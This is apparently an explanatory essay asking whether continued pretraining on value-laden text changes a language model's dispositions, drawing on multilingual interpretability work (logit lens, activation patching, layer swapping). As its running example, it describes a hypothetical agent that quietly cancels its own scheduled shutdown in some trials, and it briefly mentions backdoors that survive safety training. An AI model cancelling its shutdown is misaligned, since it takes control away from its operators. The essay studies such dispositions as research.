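# Does a stable middle-layer concept space mean that continued pretraining leaves a language model's dispositions untouched?

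## What is the argument, and what would it mean for a disposition to be untouched?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining, and often train it further afterward. In continued pretraining, they resume next-token prediction on new raw text. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pre-training for Language Adaptation*, describe this as a popular way to adapt existing models.

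Multilingual models seem to do much of their processing in a representation shared across languages. Midway through the network, an English sentence and its Korean translation produce similar internal states. Adding a language by continued pretraining seems to leave this shared representation largely in place. The argument extends this finding to values. If a model's inner workings survive a new language, perhaps they also survive new opinions. A model trained further on sermons or on stories about obedient robots would then talk differently but still be disposed to act as it did before. Whether that follows depends on what stays in place.

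### Layers and the residual stream

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position on its own. For example, attention lets the word "river" help determine what a nearby "bank" means (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

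Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the compact form:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

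Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what attention and the feed-forward part add. After the last layer, $L$, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

Layer normalization (LN) rescales the vector, the output matrix $W_U$ gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

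The layers communicate through the residual stream, which does no computing of its own. What one layer writes there stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation. A vector from the middle of the stack therefore holds what the early layers have worked out and what the late layers will use to choose a word. Researchers can read this vector as an early guess at the next word by applying $W_U$ to it before the final layer, a technique called the logit lens. "Middle layers" roughly means the layers after those that assemble the input and before those that choose the output word, but there are no agreed boundaries.

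### Training stages, and why small teams start from someone else's model

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A base model has no settled role as an assistant, though a prompt can put it in one. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards.

Many developers now add a stage between the two, called midtraining, which changes the mix of data before post-training begins. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised material, such as code or instructions, with general pretraining text, and they treat continued pretraining as the limiting case with no general text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use "continued pretraining"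 more loosely in *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how text about AI systems affects a model's conduct. Half the tokens in their continued-pretraining stage were repeats from the earlier mix. In both usages, the model is still trained to predict the next token. Such training ordinarily adjusts the weights in every layer, so nothing in the procedure itself protects the middle ones.

The stages differ greatly in cost. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for a 32-billion-parameter model, followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining and another 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. Including post-training and evaluation, the whole process used 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors for about 56 days, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That figure excludes the cost of developing the training recipe.

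Smaller models cost less to train from scratch but are still expensive. Tice and colleagues spent about 20,000 H100 hours on each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, or $40,000 at the same price, and a controlled comparison needs several models. Their continued-pretraining stage added one billion tokens to a model that had already seen 550 billion. If compute scales with tokens, that stage took under 40 H100 hours. A university group can afford to repeat such a run with many different corpora if someone else has released the model it starts from. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so a group can start from any of them.

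If continued pretraining cannot change dispositions, the money it saves is of little use to a group studying how stories about AI shape an AI's conduct. The group would be studying mimicry, and would have to pay for full pretraining runs to study dispositions. A team adapting a model to Basque or Swahili instead wants the model's dispositions to stay the same, because its corpus of newspapers, novels and religious texts is full of values that nobody chose for the model.

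### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the reassuring argument runs like this:

1. A multilingual model works out its answers in a middle-layer concept space that its languages share.
2. Continued pretraining leaves that space stable.
3. The model's dispositions reside in that space.
4. So continued pretraining on value-laden data, meaning text that depicts, argues for or presupposes certain values or conduct, changes only surface behaviour.

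Each step needs a different kind of evidence. The evidence for step 1 comes mostly from comparing a model's internal states across languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), for instance, measures how much a sentence's nearest neighbours in one language match those of its translation in another, and finds that the overlap peaks in the middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise finds multilingual clusters in the middle layers, with early and late layers more specific to one language. This similarity shows that a shared space exists, but to show that the model computes its answers there, researchers must also intervene on the space and see the answers change.

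Testing step 2 requires comparing a single model before and after continued pretraining. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct support in *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*. They conclude that continued pretraining on a second language preserves task-solving ability in a "semantic hub" while the layers that handle input and output adjust to the new text. Part of their evidence comes from swapping layers between the original model and the further-trained one and checking how much performance the hybrid loses. They therefore measured whether the model could still do its tasks after learning a language, and they did not choose the training text for its values.

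Step 3 is a claim about where dispositions are located, and correlation can't establish it. To test it, researchers would need to find an internal direction that tracks some trait, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether behaviour changes accordingly. The step is appealing largely because of a looser intuition that later training is shallow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hong and colleagues in which fine-tuning mostly modified later layers, those associated with responses to a situation, and left more fundamental representations alone. But that work concerns fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining outlasts behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and its own method is to teach values by training on documents. On that reading, the shallowness of fine-tuning is a reason to expect pretraining-style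 text to have a larger effect on dispositions.

Researchers can test step 4, the conclusion, directly, without first testing the other three steps. They can train a model on value-laden text and measure how far the change in behaviour spreads. If it spreads well beyond the training text, either one of the premises is false or the conclusion does not follow.

### How to tell whether a disposition has changed

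A disposition differs from a capability. For example, a model may be able to flatter a user but rarely do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses "propensities" to mean systematic tendencies in behaviour, including biases, personality-like traits and value alignment. It finds that models with similar capabilities can differ in propensities enough to change their task performance in predictable ways. This somewhat weakens the inference from step 2 to step 4, since preserved task performance is evidence about capabilities.

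*AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out a stricter notion from philosophy, the dispositionalist view, on which wanting something means having a suitable set of dispositions across a variety of actual and possible circumstances. The narrow version of this view leaves out conscious experience, so one can ask about a model's dispositions without first deciding whether it feels anything. Because the dispositions must hold across possible circumstances as well as actual ones, a tendency that appears only where the prompt looks like the training text is too narrow to count.

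This suggests first testing topics that the training text did not cover. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions, each offering an AI a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, and generated training documents for 2,671 of them. They held back the other 1,503, which came from different source material, to see whether any effect carried over. The design is sound, but the held-back questions still concern AI safety. A harder test would use a subject unrelated to the documents.

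The format of the questions also matters. The same team put every question in eight forms, using four wordings with the answers in either order. This guards against a bias towards answer A, but all eight forms are still choices between two written options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a shift in the field from such stated preferences towards revealed ones, meaning what a model chooses in a richly described situation. *EigenBench* (2025) compared five models under five persona prompts (utilitarian, Taoist, corporate and so on) and found that the persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores for value alignment and the underlying model for 21%. So some differences between models are stable across personas, but a test under a single prompt may mostly measure the effect of that prompt.

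If training in English changes a model's disposition and not just its English phrasing, the change should also appear in other languages. This test is especially relevant to the argument because, if step 1 is true, a change in how the model uses a shared concept in one language may change how it uses that concept in all of them.

The last test is whether a disposition survives later training, and it needs the most care. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) finds that midtraining can steer how a model responds to later fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but that small amounts of conflicting data undo much of the effect. It would be odd to conclude that the model never had the disposition, since people can also be trained out of theirs. Survival also doesn't prove that a disposition is broad. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which backdoors,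 which are behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present, survived several kinds of safety training even though a backdoor can be very narrow. It is more informative to apply ordinary post-training that does not target the behaviour and then repeat the other tests.

A disposition is untouched, then, if the model behaves the same, within noise, on all of these before and after continued pretraining. A finite set of tests can refute this but cannot prove it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* makes the general point that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them.

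### Surface change, re-weighting and reshaping

Suppose a team continues pretraining a model on thousands of English stories in which an AI system learns that its operators will shut it down, and accepts this. The team then gives the model a job unlike anything in the stories. The model is working as an agent on a company's servers, and a scheduled shutdown will interrupt its long task. It could quietly cancel the shutdown, as it did in some fraction of trials before the new training.

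If the stories produced only a surface change, that fraction stays the same. The model writes gracious farewell speeches for fictional robots, and perhaps uses the same phrases when a user asks in English how it feels about being switched off. But it still cancels the shutdown as often as before on the server or in Korean.

With re-weighting, the fraction falls, including in Korean. The model represents shutdown, obedience and self-preservation as it did before, and can still write a convincing machine character that fights to survive. Re-weighting changes which of these concepts becomes active by default when the model acts as an AI. This fits the picture in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), in which a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and later training elicits and refines one of them. (In *persona selection model*, a shorter account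 of the same work, Anthropic says it is less confident about how complete the picture is.) The "alignment prior" of Tice and colleagues fits too. They define it as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when it plays a given persona, and this distribution can shift while the behaviours it covers stay the same.

Reshaping is a deeper change to how the model internally represents the concept of shutdown. For example, the model might have represented shutdown close to death and injury before, and close to maintenance and the end of a shift afterwards. The difference would then show up even when the model is not playing an AI, such as when it summarises a thriller or defines the word.

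A simplified formula separates the cases. Treat the middle-layer vector for an input $x$ as a sum of concept directions $c_i$, each multiplied by a strength $a_i(x)$:

$$h_{\text{mid}}(x) \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\,c_i$$

Reshaping changes the directions $c_i$. Re-weighting keeps the directions and changes the strengths $a_i(x)$ across a wide range of inputs. A surface change either alters the strengths only for inputs like the training text, or alters only how concepts are turned into words in the late layers.

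Step 4 holds only if training causes neither re-weighting nor reshaping, since either would change what the model does on the server. A stable concept space, in which the same concepts keep the same form, is direct evidence only against reshaping. Suppose the direction for accepting shutdown is identical before and after training, but its typical strength in the server task rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Comparing the directions would show no change, yet the model might now allow the shutdown. To get from step 2 to step 4, a defender of the argument has to show either that the typical strengths also stay fixed, or that dispositions depend on the form of concepts and not on how readily they become active.

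## In what language do multilingual models reason?

Meta trained Llama-2, a family of open language models, on about two trillion tokens of text. English made up 89.7% of that text and Chinese 0.13%, yet the models can work in Chinese. They might translate a Chinese question into English internally and work out the answer in English, work with meanings that belong to no language, or keep separate concepts for each language.

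Researchers have mostly debated whether the middle layers are English or language-neutral. Step 1 of the argument is compatible with both views, since all the languages can share a space that leans toward English. It would fail if the model had separate concepts for each language.

### Reading a word out of the middle of the network

The logit lens applies the model's final conversion into next-token probabilities to the vector $h_\ell$ after some earlier layer $\ell$:

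$$p_{\text{lens}}(x_{t+1}\mid h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

This takes no extra training and gives a guess at the next word for each layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. A token can be hard to assign to one language, because some tokens, such as "an", are common in English, French and German. The team therefore searched the models' 32,000-token vocabulary for Chinese words that are a single token and have single-token English translations. They used 139 such words, mostly nouns, and 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian equivalents, leaving out any that began with the same token as the English.

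They built three tasks from these words. In the translation task, the prompt lists four words with their translations and then a fifth word to translate. The repetition task has the same layout, but the model only has to copy the last word. In the cloze task, the model supplies the word missing from a sentence, such as "ball" in a sentence about what people use to play soccer and basketball.

One translation prompt ends with the French word "fleur", which the 7B model has to translate into Chinese. The last layer correctly ranks "花" highest, but middle layers yield "flower", even though the prompt contains no English.

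The translation and cloze tasks gave the same pattern at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. The pattern was weaker in the copying task, where English still rose first for German, French and Russian words, but Chinese and English rose together for Chinese words.

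### Why "flower" need not mean English

For a closer look, the team followed the 70B model as it translated into Chinese, and tracked two more quantities. Entropy measures how spread out the lens's guess is. About 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and 0 bits that a single token has all the probability. Token energy, $E$, measures how closely a vector $h$ points along the directions that the model uses for output words:

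$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{i}\cos^2(h,u_i)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos^2(u_i,u_j)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $u_i$ is the output vector for token $i$, which is a row of $W_U$. The numerator averages the squared cosine between $h$ and every output vector. The denominator averages the squared cosine between pairs of output vectors. A token energy of 20% therefore means that the typical cosine between $h$ and an output vector is a fifth of the typical cosine between two output vectors.

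| Layers of the 70B model | Entropy of the guess | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Between layers 41 and 70, only a few tokens remain likely, and the English one is the most likely. But the vector as a whole hardly points towards any words, English or otherwise. If the model had translated "fleur" into English and then worked from the translation, we would expect the vector to resemble the output vector for "flower" much more than it does.

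Wendler and colleagues conclude that these layers hold a concept, together with context and information about the target language. English words lie nearest to the concept because the training data contained so much English. On this account, the model works in concepts biased towards English rather than translating into English first. The last ten layers then pick the Chinese word and discard whatever does not help to predict it, which would explain why token energy rises there.

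This interpretation is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Low token energy shows that the vector contains a lot besides a guess at the next word, but it doesn't show what else is there. The team acknowledges that it has a limited understanding of how the space is structured.

### Other models, other slants

If exposure explains the English slant, a model trained mostly on Chinese should have a Chinese one. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, tested this on Baichuan-2, a Chinese-dominant model. When it read English text, its intermediate-layer vectors were closer to Chinese tokens and shifted to English only in the final layers. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, no language clearly dominated. The tokens nearest to its middle-layer vectors were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning.

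The paper takes its name from a theory in neuroscience, in which a central "hub" in the brain integrates meaning from regions that specialise in sight, hearing and so on. The hypothesis is that a language model likewise gives similar vectors to inputs that mean similar things, whether they arrive as Chinese, English, code, images or sound. (When Llama-2 reads an unfinished list of numbers in the programming language Python, for example, its middle layers tend towards the English word "and".)

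To test the hypothesis without the logit lens, the team ran 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences through four models and compared the vectors at each layer. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation rose above 0.8 and was clearly higher than for unrelated sentences. BLOOM showed the same trend. Two languages can evidently share a space even when the space can't be identified with a particular language using the logit lens.

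Models handle facts in much the same way. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,619 facts in 17 languages and compared LLaMA2-7B with a 560-million-parameter BLOOM model. In both, the similarity between languages peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers. Some of that similarity arises regardless of the question, because the prompts all ended in a colon, which is often the same token in different languages. The team therefore compared a question about Canada's capital with three questions in another language: its translation, one about Spain's capital, and one about Spain's official language.

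In LLaMA2, similarity to the question about Spain's official language dropped at about layer 9, and similarity to the question about Spain's capital began to drop at layer 12. Translations of the same question stayed similar until layer 28. This suggests that the model first identifies the kind of fact requested and then the specific fact, both in a form shared across languages.

The shared answer does not always reach the output. When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 had "Ottawa" in its middle layers but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Wang and colleagues trace many of the model's inconsistencies between languages to this change in the later layers. So even for a simple fact, the contents of the middle layers do not determine the model's answer.

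More multilingual training weakens a model's bias toward English but does not remove it. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) tested Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages, on 54 translation tasks. When it translated from English into Chinese, layers 20 to 27 also gave some probability to Japanese words, but English remained the strongest. On the same task, English dominated most layers of Llama 3.1-8B, while Chinese dominated those of Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Llama-2 model with further training on Chinese.

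### Two objections to a shared space

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, reject the idea of a language-neutral space. They tested open-ended writing instead of single-word answers. Four larger models each generated 720 sentences, and the researchers checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the lens's readings. As Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed English words before the French for "water", "lake" and "sun", but not before "du" or "le". In Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared ranged from 41% in Aya-23-35B to 71% in Gemma-2-27B.

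Their stronger evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to push the output in some direction. To get more love into a text, for instance, one can subtract the model's vector for "hate" from its vector for "love" and add the difference while the model writes. Vectors made from English text worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. If the space were universal, a vector made from Dutch text should steer Dutch output about as well as an English one.

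Schut and colleagues infer from this that the models choose their content words in an English-centred space. But the models were trained on far more English than Dutch, so an English vector may just be a cleaner estimate of a direction shared by both languages. Some of the team's own results fit this explanation. Vectors for the same concept in different languages were fairly similar, with a language-specific part left over. Blending a model's vectors for the same fact in two languages also shifted the language of the answer but had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the languages share a representation of the fact and that the language of the answer is represented separately. In any case, an English-centred space does not undermine step 1.

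Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, raise a more serious difficulty. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At every fourth layer, they used the lens to compare the probability of the answer choices in the prompt's language with that of the same choices in English. The smaller models favoured English in the middle layers. Gemma 2 27B favoured the prompt's language from layer 22 onward, and the larger Qwen models shifted similarly.

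Models generally did worse in languages where they shifted further from English, and their answers there agreed less with those in other languages, though the effect on knowledge transfer faded in larger models. Steering small models towards English improved their results, while steering them away from it lowered their scores and made their answers diverge.

If the trend with size is general, step 1 describes small models better than large ones, so the argument applies less well to frontier systems. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the English phase was clear in Llama-2 70B, and Wu and colleagues report that their 70B models behaved much like the small ones. The comparison by Lim and colleagues also relies on the logit lens, which measures how close a vector is to the words of each language. A large model could represent the same shared concept as a small one but add the prompt's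 language to it sooner. Researchers have to intervene in the model's processing to tell these possibilities apart.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

The "flower" that the lens decodes could be a by-product of training that plays no part in producing "花". Activation patching tests whether later layers use what is present at a given layer. Researchers run a model on a source prompt and save the vector at one layer and position. They then run it on a different, target prompt and overwrite the vector at the corresponding place:

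$$h_\ell^{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{source}}$$

The remaining layers finish the computation as usual. If the output now matches the source prompt in some respect, the copied vector carried the information that caused the match.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tried this on Llama-2-7B. Their source prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and their target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the vector at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it before layer 12, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16, it gave "limone", which is the target's concept in the source's output language. From about layer 16 onward, it gave "libro", the Italian for "book". At this position,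 the output language therefore appears in earlier layers than the concept, and researchers can change the language without changing the concept.

Two explanations remained. The model might store the concept apart from its language, or it might store a specifically German "book" and apply a German-to-Italian conversion. To decide between them, the team averaged the vectors for one concept over several languages. If the vector in language $i$ is the sum of a shared concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_i$, then averaging over $k$ languages leaves the concept intact:

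$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C+z_i)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_i$$

If each language has its own inseparable version of the concept, the average should be a muddle that the model cannot use.

Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for a concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them, and put the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt in place of the original word. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese, with higher probability than when the vector came from one language alone. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair did not produce this gain, so it came from mixing languages. They saw the same improvement in several other models, including Llama-2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. The models could also write a dictionary-style definition of an averaged concept. This is the best evidence for step 1, because it shows models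 using a representation that no single language supplied.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, applied patching to whole sentences rather than single words. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-token vector from the successful run into the failing one. As controls, they also tried the vector from a different sentence and the average vector over all successful runs. If a different sentence's vector helps just as much, the benefit does not depend on what the sentence means.

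This happened at layers 15 and 16 of the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. Whenever the successful run was a translation into English, every kind of vector switched the output to English, with gains of around 30 points on chrF++, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference. Content began to matter at layer 17. When both runs had the same target language, the right sentence's vector improved the translation by 1.8 points at that layer, while the wrong sentence's vector worsened it by 2.4. The choice between closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, came only around layer 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the stages overlapped more in Llama.

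In Gemma, some of the English in the middle layers acts as a default that is the same for every sentence, whatever its content. Part of the "flower" that the lens shows in Llama-2 might also come from such a default rather than from a slant toward English in the concept itself. The concepts would then be more neutral than they look through the lens, but nobody has run the same controls on Llama-2.

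Qian and Scherrer also patched Gemma on multiple-choice reading questions that it answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. When they patched in the vector from the matching question, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while a vector from a different question left it near chance. But the answers were letters from A to D, which are the same in every language, so this is weaker evidence of shared meaning than the jump in accuracy suggests. Patching one vector at the end of the prompt also shows only what information is available there, and the model may have computed that information elsewhere.

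### What the lens leaves out

The logit lens scores a vector only against the vectors for output words. Any part of it at right angles to all of them would add nothing to the scores, even though later layers could still use it. Llama-2's output vectors span the whole space, so no direction is completely hidden, but they are concentrated in some directions, with a quarter of the principal components accounting for half of the variance. At a token energy of 20%, most of a middle-layer vector lies in directions that barely affect the scores.

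The lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, corrects for this with what it calls the Jacobian lens. The method works out how a small change to the vector at layer $\ell$ would change the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. It averages this effect over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

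$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens recovers sensible words where the logit lens does not, although readings from the first third of the model are still mostly noise.

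The Jacobian lens is an improvement, but it doesn't settle which language a model reasons in. In its basic form, it still describes a vector in single vocabulary tokens, so a reading of "flower" could reflect either an English word or a language-neutral concept that the lens labels in English. Its coverage is also limited, since the part of a vector that a handful of these tokens can express never accounted for more than 10% of the vector's variance.

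This small part strongly influences what a model can report. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped in the readable part of another item's vector, the new item entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector.

But much of what a model does requires no report. In an example from the same paper, the model correctly continued a passage with a past-tense verb, but "past" appeared in the lens's readings only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model had been using the property in a form that the lens did not detect. A model could hold a value in the same way, acting on it in every language without the lens detecting it.

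### How far step 1 holds

Step 1 is well supported for concrete words, by patching experiments in several model families and at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. For facts, the support comes mainly from similarity and decoding. The sharing is also partial, since the languages keep components of their own and some larger models lean towards the language of the prompt. Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts, not ones specific to a single language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

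These experiments are even further from testing values. The closest is one in which Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts, using the difference between the model's vectors for "Good" and "Bad". In Spanish, steering with the English words moved the average sentiment score from 0.143 up to 0.159 or down to 0.139, while the standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.03. In Chinese, steering upward with the English words left the score almost unchanged, and steering upward with the Chinese words lowered it. Wu and colleagues call cross-lingual steering consistently successful, but these effects are too small to support that claim. Their interventions on images had much stronger effects, in the best cases making a model report a false colour at least 80% of the time, but colours are not much like values.

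This evidence also does not establish what dispositions a model has. A prompt that ends in "fleur" determines which concept the model needs, whereas the agent facing a scheduled shutdown can either allow it or cancel it. Even if patching showed that the agent has one concept of shutdown for both English and Korean, researchers would still not know how often it cancels the shutdown in either language.

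## Does continued pretraining leave the middle layers as they were?

Further training on several billion tokens of Basque could leave a model with a rather different shared concept space. According to step 2, this does not happen. The best evidence for step 2 comes from layer-swapping experiments.

### Transplanting layers

Two models that started from the same weights have matrices of the same size in the same places, so researchers can copy some layers from one and the rest from the other. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They wanted a model that could do maths in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Japanese, but had no maths training data in those languages. For Swahili, the procedure was:

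1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on maths problems in English and another on general instructions in Swahili.
2. Keep the middle layers of the maths model.
3. Replace its first three to five layers, and up to two of its last layers, with those of the Swahili model.
4. Optionally, average the two models' weights in a layer or two at each join, to soften the transition.
5. Average the parts outside the layers, such as the output matrix.

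The hybrids beat both parent models by an average of 10% on a maths benchmark in the four languages. Averaging at the joins made no significant difference. The team suggests that the training runs were too short for the two models to diverge much.

For a hybrid to work, the maths model's middle layers have to use what the Swahili model's early layers write into the residual stream. If the Swahili training had moved the concept of subtraction to a new direction, the maths layers would still respond to the old direction, and the hybrid would make arithmetic errors. The hybrid's success suggests that both models kept their concepts in roughly the same form. But both had only been fine-tuned briefly, which is much milder than continued pretraining.

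Tran and colleagues ran the equivalent test for continued pretraining, using models of several sizes and architectures and second languages from diverse families and scripts. Swapping half of the parameters between the original model and the further-trained one reduced performance by only 0.3%, but replacing the attention components degraded it substantially. Attention weights also changed more than feed-forward weights and correlated more strongly with neurons specific to one language. Their explanation is that attention routes the new language to the existing semantic hub.

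Such a small loss would be hard to explain if training had thoroughly rearranged the concept space, so swaps are a good test for reshaping. They are a poor test for re-weighting, because a benchmark typically records only whether the model ranked the right answer first, and a concept could become noticeably more or less active without changing the top answer.

A model also doesn't seem to need to change its middle layers to learn a language. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B on five billion tokens from each of five language families in turn, while holding layers 10 to 15 fixed. Average perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between (lower is better), fell from 10.19 to 7.56, close to the 7.30 reached when every layer could change. With those layers frozen, reading comprehension ended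 up slightly above the original model's. The middle layers may still change when they aren't frozen, even if they don't need to.

### The middle layers after 100 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text

Swallow underwent much more continued pretraining. Its developers trained Llama-2 on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese and the rest English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the 13B version of Swallow with the original Llama-2 and with LLM-jp, a model trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

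They used the logit lens on 166 words in translation, repetition and cloze tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues. A Japanese word often takes several tokens, so they fed the tokens in one by one and, at each layer, multiplied the probabilities that the lens gave for them. When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers showed English, LLM-jp's showed mostly Japanese, and Swallow's showed both. When the answer was in French or Chinese, Swallow's middle layers still showed both English and Japanese, with English more probable.

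The extra training evidently made Japanese more visible without removing English. Part of this change may come from vocabulary. Swallow has 43,176 tokens and Llama-2 has 32,000, so Llama-2 builds many Japanese characters from character codes. The lens can show a word more easily when the model has a token for it, so some of the Japanese in Swallow's middle layers could reflect new tokens for concepts the model already had. That reading would fit step 2 well.

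In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues took 30 English words and their Japanese equivalents and calculated the average change in Swallow's vector between layer 26, where the lens usually showed the English word, and layer 40, the last layer. Adding this average change to a layer-26 vector changed the lens's top predictions from English to Japanese. Because the same change worked for different words, Swallow still seems to keep a word's meaning largely separate from its language.

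The team also asked the models, in Japanese, which month the new school term starts in Japan, and the results are harder to reconcile with unchanged middle layers. In Llama-2's middle layers, the favoured answer was "nine", for September, when American schools start. The correct answer, "four", for April, became the favoured one only in later layers. In Swallow, "nine" appeared just once, at layer 36.

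One question can't prove much, but it illustrates a different kind of change. Swallow presumably has much the same concepts of April and September as Llama-2, but a different one becomes active when the subject is school. This is a small example of re-weighting. It happened because Japanese text contains facts about Japan as well as Japanese grammar. It also contains Japanese views on, for example, whether a junior employee should contradict a manager.

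### Damage that perplexity does not show

Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens, once on its own and once in a mix that was 20% English. They tested both models on multiple-choice questions in Basque and on Copain, a set of puzzles that test in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. A puzzle might give three lines like "85, 24, 63: 85", then a list of numbers with no answer. The model has to infer that the rule is to pick the largest number. The puzzles contain no words, so knowing Basque doesn't help.

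| Model | Perplexity on Basque | Basque questions | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Trained on Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Trained on Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |

Both models learned to predict Basque about equally well, but the one trained only on Basque lost more than half of its ability to solve the puzzles and scored only a few points above guessing on the Basque questions. Its puzzle score dropped nearly to zero within the first few steps of training and then recovered only partly.

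The Basque-only model's weights moved sharply at the same time. After 100 steps, they were seven times as far from their starting values as the mixed-language model's weights were, and after 1,000 steps they were 15 times as far. They changed more in the first ten steps than the mixed-language model's weights did in all 10,000. Including English only in the first 1,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout. So did leaving English out and repeatedly averaging the weights with their earlier values, which limits how far they move.

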